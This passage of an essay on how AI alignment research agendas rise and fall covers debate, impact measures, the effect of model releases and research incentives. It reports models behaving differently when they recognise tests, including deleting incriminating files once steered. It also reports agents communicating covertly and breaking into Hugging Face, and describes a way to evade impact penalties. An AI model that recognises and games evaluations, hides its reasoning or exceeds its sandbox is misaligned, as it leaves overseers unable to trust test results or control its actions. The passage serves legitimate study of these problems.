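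Researchers still pursue the goal of amplification, though they have dropped the procedure. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, begin Google DeepMind's plan against misalignment with "amplified oversight", which uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. They accept that human overseers alone will not be enough for sufficiently powerful systems. It is as unclear now as it was in 2018 whether people can split the questions that matter into parts they can judge.

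### Debate

In the same year, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the honest debater would win even when the judge couldn't have found the answer alone. Their theoretical argument uses a simplified judge who can only check short calculations. Such a judge can solve problems in the class NP with advice from one AI, and problems in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is much larger, when two AIs debate perfectly.

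"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that could see only six pixels of each image. Given random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one of them honest, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem that had come up in debates between people, and they had no general solution to it. A dishonest debater can make an argument with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which one. Her opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. If the judge examines one step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. He can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because many long arguments are sound.

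This objection seemed like a good reason to abandon debate, and some people did, but research on it later resumed. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate designed to handle the hidden mistake. One AI breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided that the answer does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates. This only partly answers the objection, because nobody knows how often real questions meet that condition.

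Barnes and Christiano described the obstacle precisely enough for other people to work on it five years later. Of these five agendas, debate has made the clearest comeback in Lakatos's sense.

### Impact measures

Researchers working on impact measures wanted an AI to do its job without disturbing everything else. If someone rewards a robot only for reaching the far side of a room, it has no reason to go around a vase in its path. The researchers tried to penalise large effects of any kind, rather than list everything worth protecting.

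Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli measured an effect by how much it changed the robot's ability to achieve other goals. In simplified form, the robot maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, Qᵢ is how well the robot could then pursue some other goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the quick route earns 5 but pushes a crate into a corner for good, which lowers the robot's score on a goal involving the crate by 8. A longer route earns 4 and changes that score by only 1. With λ = 0.5, the quick route is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and the long one 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the robot walks around the crate. In simple grid worlds this worked even when the researchers chose the other goals at random.

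Stuart Armstrong found a way around the penalty. The formula measures only what the robot itself can do, so the robot could build a second machine to carry out its plans while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged. The penalty would stay small however much the second machine did. Researchers discussed several repairs, but none became an accepted solution.

The decline of impact measures probably had more to do with language models. A robot in a grid world learns about crates and vases only through its reward. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people don't want broken, so it made more sense to train the model to follow instructions sensibly than to write a formula for side effects. This doesn't resolve the original worry, because a model can predict that people would object to a side effect and still cause it.

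Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), came late in this line of work. He and Victoria Krakovna, who designed another well-known impact measure, are now listed as core contributors to Shah and colleagues' plan. The plan's abstract mentions oversight, robust training, monitoring and access control, but not impact measures. Two of the people best placed to judge the agenda have apparently chosen to work on other things, though a plan's abstract is unlikely to explain why.

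### Old agendas under new names

Another view is that alignment has hardly any turnover. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the field had many new groups but almost no new agendas, and that nearly everything on a recent list was at least five years old. The contributor saw eliciting latent knowledge as a new version of what Christiano had been doing all along. People in the discussion wondered whether newcomers were too modest to start their own agendas, whether the field's first members had been unusually able, or whether joining an existing agenda was easier.

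If an agenda is mainly a problem, it doesn't end when researchers drop a method, because the problem is still there. But a researcher who spent three years on impact measures would say that something had ended.

When an agenda is renamed, it is useful to check whether the old objections still apply. For example, any method in which people judge long arguments by AI systems has to deal with hidden mistakes, whether or not it is called debate. Similarly, an assistant that learns what its user wants can still learn the wrong thing and be confident in it. Newcomers can easily miss these objections because they won't find them by searching for the new name.

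### What a good closing report would contain

A researcher who leaves an agenda could save others a lot of time by writing a few pages on what she originally expected, why she expected it, and what she tried, including attempts that were not interesting enough to publish. She would separate what she now believes about the idea from her reasons for working on something else, because readers tend to confuse the two. Most usefully, she would name a result or a change in AI systems that would make the work worth restarting. For example, Taylor's successors might have written that quantilisers would deserve another look if companies stopped using KL penalties.

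MIRI said openly in 2020 that its newer research had largely failed, but it gave outsiders few details to learn from. Redwood Research gave them more with one of its first large projects. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues tried to build a filter that would almost never let a story-writing model describe an injury. They paid people to look for failures and trained the filter on what those people found. This roughly doubled the time needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes for people using a special tool, and the team announced the result in fairly cheerful terms.

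Later in 2022 the Redwood team added a note to the announcement saying that its tone had been too positive for such weak results. In a separate post, they explained that they had wanted near-perfect reliability and had fallen well short, since the filter still failed on randomly chosen examples. They said the project had produced much less progress on alignment than they had hoped, but that they had not shown the method to be a dead end, because their own training choices might explain the poor results. Anyone considering the method again can learn from this record why Redwood stopped, and that its decision to stop is only weak evidence against the method.

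## How much do new frontier models redirect alignment research?

Research on impact measures declined largely because language models changed which experiments seemed worth running. Alignment researchers had little control over this change, since a few companies decide when to release frontier models, and a new model can make other people's research plans look dated within months.

A model release can redirect research in three ways. It can provide evidence about what advanced AI will be like. The success of deep learning did this for people who had thought advanced AI would need a deep theory of intelligence. A release can also make new experiments possible. For example, researchers can't study how a model behaves when it recognizes signs that it is being tested until some model can recognize them. Finally, a release can draw attention, leading students and funders to ask about the new system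 even though they have learned nothing new about alignment.

A new model can redirect research by providing evidence about the alignment problem, by making new work possible, or by drawing attention to a topic. Only the first involves updating beliefs about the problem. The second can still justify a move, because work that was impossible last year may be the best use of researchers' time now. Attention alone isn't evidence that a topic matters, although the money that follows may make the topic easier to study. A rough way to tell the three apart is to ask whether researchers could have written the first papers published after a release without the new model.

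### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and the research that grew out of it tried to align general-purpose language models. An early example is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. But OpenAI researchers had already trained GPT-2, the previous model, on human preferences in 2019. Alignment research was also growing overall, and Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in activity from 2015 onwards. GPT-3 therefore mostly strengthened a forecast that people like Christiano had made years earlier, and gave them a better model to experiment on.

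ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Again, the main lines of work came first. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an April 2022 paper on training an assistant with human feedback and a December 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, which gives a model explicit values through a written set of principles. The December paper came out only days or weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT can't have influenced it much.

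Afterwards, the number of people doing such work grew. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that work on alignment and on testing had accelerated notably. By 2025 researchers were publishing more than 200 papers a year on preference alignment alone, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026).

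Some of the early research response to ChatGPT clearly reflected attention to the product. *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months* (2023) examined 48 preprints and 104 other papers that mentioned ChatGPT in their titles or abstracts. The preprints were mainly about education and practical uses.

Silva and Oduro's figures also show agent foundations falling from 17.6% of 35 safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% of 1,290 in 2025. That is about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the share fell because the total grew. The counts are rough, and most agent foundations work appears outside conferences, but they suggest that the new models did not draw many people away from it. Instead, the models brought many newcomers into the field, nearly all of whom worked on something else, which is closer to a selection effect than to researchers changing their minds.

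### Visible reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before they answer. If the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing, an overseer can read it for signs of bad intent. There was soon much more research on whether it does.

Older models could also write out their steps when asked. In July 2023, 14 months before o1-preview, Anthropic published two papers on whether those steps were faithful, meaning that they reflected how the model reached its answer. In one, researchers added mistakes to a model's written reasoning, or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same despite an added mistake, the model probably hadn't relied on what it wrote. The other paper found that the reasoning became more faithful when the model split a question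 into smaller ones.

Anthropic's blog lists nothing more on visible reasoning until spring 2025. In March its researchers reported some evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not hide information in the wording of its reasoning, since training the model on paraphrases did not worsen its performance. In April they reported that reasoning models don't always say what they think. Three months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged more research on reading models' reasoning and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

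The question predates the release, but the release made it more important. In 2023 it concerned a way of prompting models. By 2025 several companies were training their best models to reason in writing, and it seemed more likely that the first dangerous systems would do the same. Researchers updated their view of the problem in response, and the new models also gave them far more reasoning to study.

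Reasoning models made interpretability harder because its tools mostly examine a single pass through a network, which produces one word or part of a word. A reasoning model may make thousands of passes, choosing each word partly at random. In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind called the interpretability of reasoning models "extremely neglected". One method it recommended keeps the first part of a chain of thought fixed and has the model complete the rest many times. If the model reaches the right answer in 40 of 100 attempts that start just before a certain sentence, and in 85 of 100 that start just after it, that sentence evidently mattered a great deal, and researchers can examine it more closely.

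### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. One of the company's alignment tests puts a model in 100 invented situations where it could gain by misbehaving. In one, the model has been passing its employer's techniques to students. It learns that a scan is about to expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the situations. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% it remarked that it seemed to be facing a test.

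Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how researchers checked whether the remarks explained the perfect score. They computed four directions in the model's activations from the differences between paired prompts, and took ten more from sparse autoencoder features with labels like "fake or suspicious content". They then pushed the model's activations away from these directions and ran the test again.

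All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also brought misbehaviour back, at rates of up to 8–9%, though most produced 1–5% or none. When the researchers pushed along ten random features with the same force, the model still mentioned tests somewhat less but never misbehaved, so disrupting the network probably doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour. The altered model deleted the incriminating files. The unaltered model had refused to do so without mentioning a test, which is weak evidence that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

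The common summary that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% because it recognised the tests, and 8% once it could not, slightly oversimplifies the case. The 8% is the highest result from 14 directions, at strengths that the researchers had tuned by hand to produce visible effects. Misbehaviour rose from zero to only one or a few cases in 50 situations about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. Even at its worst on these tests, the altered model misbehaved less than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, argued that this was not the main reason for the better scores, because they also improved in tests that the model could not have distinguished from ordinary use.

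The model's motive is also uncertain. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic pointed out that noticing a test might instead remind a model of its ethical principles, without any strategy.

The ability to recognise tests may not have been new. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and found that it brought up the possibility of a test, unprompted, in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. Older models may have recognised tests too but mentioned it less often. If so, the release gave researchers reason to doubt past results as well as to worry about future models, and they could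 have begun some of this work earlier.

### What it changed for interpretability teams

The effect on testing at Anthropic was quick. In October 2025 the company declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of tests involving blackmail and murder. It said the model had often recognised the scenarios, so its behaviour in them might not be representative (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). In January 2026 Anthropic updated its automated auditing tool, Petri, to better counter test recognition, and in March it published a way to measure how easily audits can be distinguished from real use. Outside the company, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research and how well they could distinguish tests from deployment.

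The case gave interpretability researchers a problem that suited their skills. A company can make its tests more realistic, but a more capable model may still recognize them. Altering the model's activations does not depend on fooling it. Google DeepMind's team listed test recognition among the problems it wanted others to work on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 people were working full-time on pragmatic interpretability by then. Newcomers now learn about the phenomenon early. A course from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, includes silent test recognition as an example of a finding its students should be able to name.

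Yet Sonnet 4.5 can't have caused DeepMind's change of direction, most of which came before it. In December 2025, the team said the change had happened over the past year. In an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda had already said that models were good at noticing tests, and that interpretability might be able to detect or even disable their thoughts about being tested. He said he had changed his view because the ambition to understand models fully hadn't worked out very well. Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the interview, gave the team a striking demonstration of a plan it already had, and probably did more to recruit other people to that plan than to form it.

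### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites this incident and another during the institute's own testing as signs that developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave.

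The attack is better evidence about the problem than most model releases, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. It is too early to say how much research the attack will redirect, and any count will have to allow for work that was already under way. For example, in April 2026, before the attack, Anthropic published a study in which teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

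Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that visible reasoning is becoming less informative about what models do. The next year or two should show whether the researchers who took up the popular agenda of studying visible reasoning will revise it.

### Measuring the effect of a release

An event study could put numbers on these effects. A researcher picks a release with a known date and counts papers on a topic before and after it. She does the same for a comparison topic that the release should not have affected, and subtracts one change from the other:

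effect = (topic after − topic before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

When both topics are growing by percentages, it makes more sense to divide one growth factor by the other. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) provides suitable figures for five large AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. From 2022 to 2023, these papers grew at least 2.8-fold, while the conferences as a whole grew 1.4-fold. Dividing the first factor by the second leaves at least a twofold increase to be explained by ChatGPT and whatever else happened that year. Khanbayov and Kurban contrast this jump with the steady growth of reinforcement learning and make no claim about causes.

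They are right to be careful, because two of the five conferences, ICLR and CVPR, had closed submissions for 2023 before ChatGPT came out. Its release cannot explain the papers there. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) warns of the same problem with journal articles. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) leaves out December 2022, when few people had had time to adopt ChatGPT, but a month is too short a gap for research that takes a year. A topic may also have been growing before the release, so *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tests whether a trend became steeper afterward, not just whether the level rose.

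A good comparison topic is hard to find. ChatGPT reached every field at once but affected them differently. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) found that collaborations became more varied in computer science after the release but less varied in economics. In a small field like alignment, the comparison topic may also lose people to the topic under study. If ten researchers switch, the comparison topic shrinks by ten and the studied topic grows by ten. Subtracting the first change from the second gives an effect of 20, twice the number of people who moved.

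The choice of dates can even reverse the apparent effect of a release. Judging by titles and summaries, the share of items on Anthropic's blog that are mainly about visible reasoning rises from none of six in the year before o1-preview's release to three of 30 in the year after. Over the whole list, the share falls from two of 15 before the release to four of 63 after it. These numbers are tiny and come from one company. Even the date of the event is debatable, because Anthropic released its own first reasoning model only in February 2025, and its staff could use that model before the public could.

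### Chasing models and neglecting slow problems

Some researchers object that if the field follows each new model, it will never spend enough time on problems that take a long time to solve. Conferences accepted about 37 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020, but the number on agent foundations hardly grew. Work on the latest model can also become outdated quickly. DeepMind's team thinks models will probably come to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would stop researchers from reading that reasoning and make much of the research on doing so obsolete.

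The team replies that new settings hold the easiest discoveries because few people have looked there. It thinks a researcher can have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models than by studying sparse autoencoders. The work on Sonnet 4.5 supports this, since a very simple technique exposed a weakness in a leading company's safety tests. Some opportunities are also temporary. If models stop reasoning in words, nobody will be able to study how trustworthy their written reasoning was.

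This is good advice for someone choosing her next project, but less good for a whole field. If everyone works where discoveries are easiest, the easy ones soon run out, and the field has made no progress on the hard ones. An easy discovery may also be useless for the next model.

Studying new models can sometimes help with slow problems, though. For years, people could discuss Soares and Fallenstein's warning about testing systems smarter than their designers only in the abstract. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not smarter than its designers, but it let researchers measure one way such tests can fail.

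## Do incentives and status decide which agendas survive?

An agenda lasts only if people keep working on it, and people tend to stay where they can get results, salaries and respect. Several alignment researchers have argued that these rewards shape the field more than evidence about what would make AI safe does.

### Wentworth's selection model

In December 2024 John Wentworth compared alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* assumes that most of the field behaves this way, leaving the argument for that to other essays, and tries to explain how it could have happened.

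He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a first project. Alice works on ELK. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate and produces some toy results. He feels he is making progress, and his funders keep paying him because they can see his results but can't easily measure how much those results help humanity survive. Nobody compares the value of the two problems.

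A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 80% of the people on the hard problem leave, compared with 20% of those on the easy one. The field eventually settles with four times as many people on the easy problem as on the hard one. An outsider who saw only these totals might think researchers had judged the easy problem far more promising.

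Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problem may also be the right one. If his model is correct, the field would look the same either way, so an agenda's popularity is weak evidence of its worth. Alice responded sensibly to evidence about her own chances, but the field lost someone who had just learned why ELK is hard.

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to companies through a hypothetical story. A chief executive wants to build advanced AI first and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another has a view that might permit racing if interpreted loosely. The executive adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than the adviser's own. Wentworth calls the executive Sam and the advisers Eliezer and Paul, so his targets are obvious, but he offers no evidence that events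 went this way.

Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because newcomers seem to drift towards easy problems before anyone rewards them for it. A third character, Carol, notices that tampering with sensors can hide a failure completely, which removes the feedback researchers would use to correct their mistakes. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by saying that she is simplifying the problem, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard part. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never considers whether her choice needs justifying, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

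This second account is much harder to test. Someone could record how long people stay with ELK and why they leave. But Wentworth expects a person who loses one excuse to find another promptly, so nothing Carol could say would count against his account. Good scientists also simplify a problem when they can't solve the full version.

### Is it a fault to work on what is tractable?

A later LessWrong reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because people should weigh a problem's importance against their chance of making progress on it. On this view, Alice was right to leave, and any funders who would have stopped paying her would have been right too.

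I find this convincing about Alice but less so about the field. A few months of work can show that a problem can't be solved in that time, but not whether it needs five years or will never be solved. If most newcomers get only short trials, the field will abandon both kinds of problem at about the same rate.

The reviewer also repeated a point from Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably so and partly because of incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If that is normal, a lot of weak work on easy problems doesn't show that alignment is in unusual trouble. It matters more whether the few people with a real chance at the hard problems can keep working on them.

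Wentworth thinks most recruits couldn't make progress on those problems even if they stayed. He blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs. He thinks it brings in fairly typical science undergraduates, while the core problems require roughly the ability of someone with a physics doctorate. He would recruit physicists and keep them mostly separate from the existing field. The reviewer said he was wrong about several checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS fellows, but gave no figures. If the fellows are stronger than Wentworth supposes, lack of skill explains their choice of topics less well.

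People involved in ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth held up as a model, were divided about his essay. One of its organisers agreed that mathematical work was neglected but thought it silly to dismiss sparse autoencoders and debate entirely. A theorist replied that an extra researcher now contributes more by doing theory than by doing experiments, because so few people do theory. That is a good reason to fund work on hard problems, whether or not other researchers are fooling themselves.

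### Ngo's history of pragmatic alignment

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In August 2026 he argued in *What just happened?* that company incentives had turned prosaic alignment into support for building AI.

Around 2018, researchers were considering iterated amplification, debate, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. The people behind these proposals then worked mostly on RLHF, which they described as a first step. Ngo thinks they more or less never took the next one. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on supervision at OpenAI, and neither made much progress.

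He blames the practice of justifying projects by their expected effect on the future, and most researchers' reluctance to criticise powerful people in public. Researchers could justify almost anything this way because the future could go in so many ways, and weak justifications went unchallenged. Eventually, he argues, the field accepted nearly any argument of this kind for building AI systems or allying with AI companies.

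The history of the projects is the best-documented part of Ngo's case. OpenAI's WebGPT let a language model browse the internet, and one rationale was that a model able to look things up would be more honest. That was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presented the work as alignment research. Sparrow later became important to the development of Gemini, Google's commercial model.

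Ngo has first-hand evidence, though only about his own motives. He says money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Ngo mostly has to infer when he writes about other people. He found no public criticism of OpenAI by Paul Christiano from Christiano's years working there. That silence could reflect self-deception, ordinary discretion or honest agreement. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, one of the decisions that outsiders now attribute to him.

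At least one of these inferences was wrong. Ngo had accused Dario Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo had inferred his claim from Amodei's leadership of the work, and he withdrew it. He also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of work like RLHF, had praised a follow-up paper for measuring how hard one could push the method before it broke down. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the RLHF research as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

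Sam Marks, an ELK prize-winner who now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the order in which Christiano and others had worked and said he would have made the same choices. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to succeed, they couldn't have known whether the debating helped or the model had just benefited from human feedback. He also expects almost any progress in alignment to make AI more profitable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. A commenter on the first post in Ngo's series, *What just happened?*, suggested that improving AI had been much easier than aligning it. If so, the field could have ended up where it did without anyone deceiving themselves.

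Another reader asked why Christiano and Jacob Hilton had left OpenAI for an organization as small as ARC if money and prestige influenced people so strongly. Ngo answered that the benefits of staying at a company diminish after a few years, so these departures were not very surprising. But if his account fits both those who stay and those who leave, it is hard to test against individual careers. One reader added that Ngo's own contrarian posts had earned him considerable status.

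Ngo makes a strong case that companies kept the parts of alignment research that improved their products. His case that researchers rationalised their choices is much weaker. The first claim doesn't depend on the second, because a company can hire sincere researchers and still fund only the parts of their agenda that it can sell.

A researcher who worked on the study *Safetywashing* commented on Ngo's post that about half the safety benchmarks the team tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. Safety research judged by one of those benchmarks will seem to advance whenever companies build a more capable model, even if the research contributed nothing, so a researcher like Wentworth's Bob would have results to show his funders every year.

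### Did admiration keep interpretability on top?

When Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks in December 2025, Dan Hendrycks said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He said mechanistic interpretability had dominated for years because the community worships people it regards as geniuses, and he named Chris Olah, whom he called a close friend of the inner circle.

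Olah had earned his reputation through his work. Amodei credits him as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding what happens inside neural networks. Amodei is hardly neutral, since he runs Anthropic, where Olah works. But Ngo, a harsh critic of Anthropic, also admires Olah's research, especially the work that came before sparse autoencoders. It was therefore reasonable to take Olah's next idea seriously. The risk is that, as in an information cascade, people can follow a respected person's choice without consulting their own evidence.

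Hendrycks says that he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems because he was already sceptical. What he wrote at the time in the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, partly supports this. He explained that he and his co-authors had avoided a broad call for interpretability in favour of specific problems about transparency, which they considered more tractable and neglected. That judgement about priorities was unfashionable, and it has held up well. But a topic can be less neglected simply because many people already work on it, so his explanation doesn't amount to a prediction that the work would disappoint.

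Hendrycks also cites the discussion of transparency in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) as an early criticism. But that list made transparency one of its four main headings, alongside alignment, robustness and monitoring, so Woodside and Hendrycks evidently still thought it worth working on. Hendrycks deserves credit for doubting the dominant approach early, but this doubt falls short of a prediction that sparse autoencoders would perform worse than linear probes.

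In his account of the same years, Nanda instead blames his team for measuring the wrong thing and interpretability researchers, himself included, for being too fond of elaborate and intellectually satisfying methods. He doesn't mention deference to Olah. He thanks several people who had made his points before he did, including Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague who he says was right about many of them well before the team was. So at least some of the mistakes were foreseeable, and the team could easily have consulted the people who foresaw them.

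Deference and taste are hard to separate, because both would lead people to an elegant method that an admired researcher had developed. If deference were the main cause, sparse autoencoders should have been most popular among people close to Olah and lost support once those people moved on. University groups with little connection to him were still publishing on the method in late 2026. That makes taste, or the convenience of free tools, a more likely reason the work has lasted, though admiration for Olah may have helped it start.

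### Mentors, funders and employers

Different parts of the field also give prestige for different things. One commenter on Ngo's history complained that people who have worked at AI companies get more respect than researchers at MIRI. He had searched YouTube and found many appearances by Ngo but only a couple of talks by Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction. Another commenter, who organises private events, replied that he would much rather invite Garrabrant, and that in his circle working at an AI company damages a person's reputation. A newcomer may therefore learn to admire different agendas depending on whom she meets first.

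Training programmes and small grants can further narrow a junior researcher's choices. One commenter gave the example of AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. Redwood Research took it up for reasons that depended partly on its own position and the strategic situation. According to the commenter, many junior researchers copied the topic without understanding those reasons and wasted much of their time. They felt they had to start building things by about the third day, when it might have been better to spend six weeks reading and two weeks writing proposals for experiments that companies could run. The commenter suspected that mentors and grantmakers would have welcomed such a plan, but that the junior researchers were afraid to ask.

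This fits the cascade model unusually well. The juniors could see what Redwood had chosen but didn't fully understand why, although it had published more of its reasoning on control than on its later work. If a mentor explains the reasons for an agenda, including what would make her drop it, students can check those reasons for themselves.

Funders have a similar influence on a larger scale. One reader of the first post in Ngo's series thought that having a single major funder, Open Philanthropy, had strongly distorted alignment research. Ngo replied that the number of funders mattered less than Open Philanthropy's strong agenda, which conflicted with that of the field's founders. The 2016 dispute over MIRI's grants is an example of this conflict, although Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI far more money than the verdict of Open Philanthropy's advisers seemed to justify.

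Jan Kulveit says that in early 2023 his group, Alignment of Complex Systems in Prague, discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group published none of this because it didn't want to speed up AI, and worked instead on a theory of agents composed of other agents. For about the next two years it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kulveit believes that if the group had pursued the capability ideas, it might have grown, and its members might have become richer and better known. He can't know that, and the group's funding has increased since the start of 2026. But he is surely right that funders find it hard to reward restraint, since anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea.

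Employers influence agendas partly by deciding what their researchers can publish. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that from 2018 the company steered researchers away from discussing existential risk in public. The safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal lobbying, and the material still had to be positive in tone. The resistance came mainly from middle managers who didn't realise highly capable AI might arrive soon. Marks says he now publishes less of his work at Anthropic. Some of the unpublished work is routine, some would reveal how the company trains its models, and some makes those models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about competitors. Outsiders therefore get a distorted picture of which agendas companies pursue and which work.

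These are individual recollections, mostly from people with strong views about the field. They show that mentors, funders and employers can steer research, but not how often they do. A fellowship programme could learn more about mentors' influence by asking applicants which agenda they favour before they arrive and assigning some of those with no strong preference to mentors at random. It could then check three years later how many still work on their first mentor's topic.

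Companies have good commercial reasons to fix problems that customers and executives can see, so that work will probably get done whether or not a particular researcher volunteers for it. Marks notes that companies can often reassign staff who aren't primarily motivated by safety to alignment work that improves products. A researcher may therefore do more good on problems that are harder to notice or explain. But it is also hardest to show results on those problems, which is the difficulty Wentworth raises with Alice.

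### When everyone asks the same assistant

Many alignment researchers now use AI agents to write code, run experiments and criticise ideas. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong warned that this could push the whole field in the same direction. If agents do some kinds of research badly or refuse to do them, researchers who persist with that work will look inefficient. If agents favour a certain hypothesis about how networks represent concepts, it could become the default assumption without anyone having argued for it. Because nearly the whole field uses the same few models, their biases would not cancel out as the biases of many separate colleagues might.

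This would weaken the independence test. If several groups got their interpretation of their results from the same model, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one group's opinion. This could happen even if the groups didn't know about each other's work, so an outsider looking for signs of copying would find none.

The warning is a conjecture, and AI tools could also have the opposite effect. A reader of Ngo's history argued that these tools let people without institutional support do research cheaply, which could keep unfashionable ideas alive. A researcher no funder will back can now run experiments that once required a team.

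Which effect is larger probably depends on the problem. Marks thinks AI speeds up work with checkable answers much more than work such as investigating a model's behaviour or making sense of an unclear situation. For example, an agent can try hundreds of variations overnight to raise a benchmark score, but it is much less help in working out whether the benchmark measures anything important. The writer who raised the worry suggested that funders should deliberately support research that language models do badly, and should soon find out which research that is.

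## Is alignment more prone to fashion than mainstream machine learning?

Mentors, funders and free tools influence what people study in most technical fields. If machine learning researchers take up and drop methods much as alignment researchers do, then turnover that looks like herding may be normal for a fast-moving field and only weak evidence about alignment in particular. Machine learning is the natural comparison because the two fields share models, conferences and many people. It is also old enough to have twice abandoned neural networks, which it now uses for nearly everything.

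### How researchers dropped neural networks and came back

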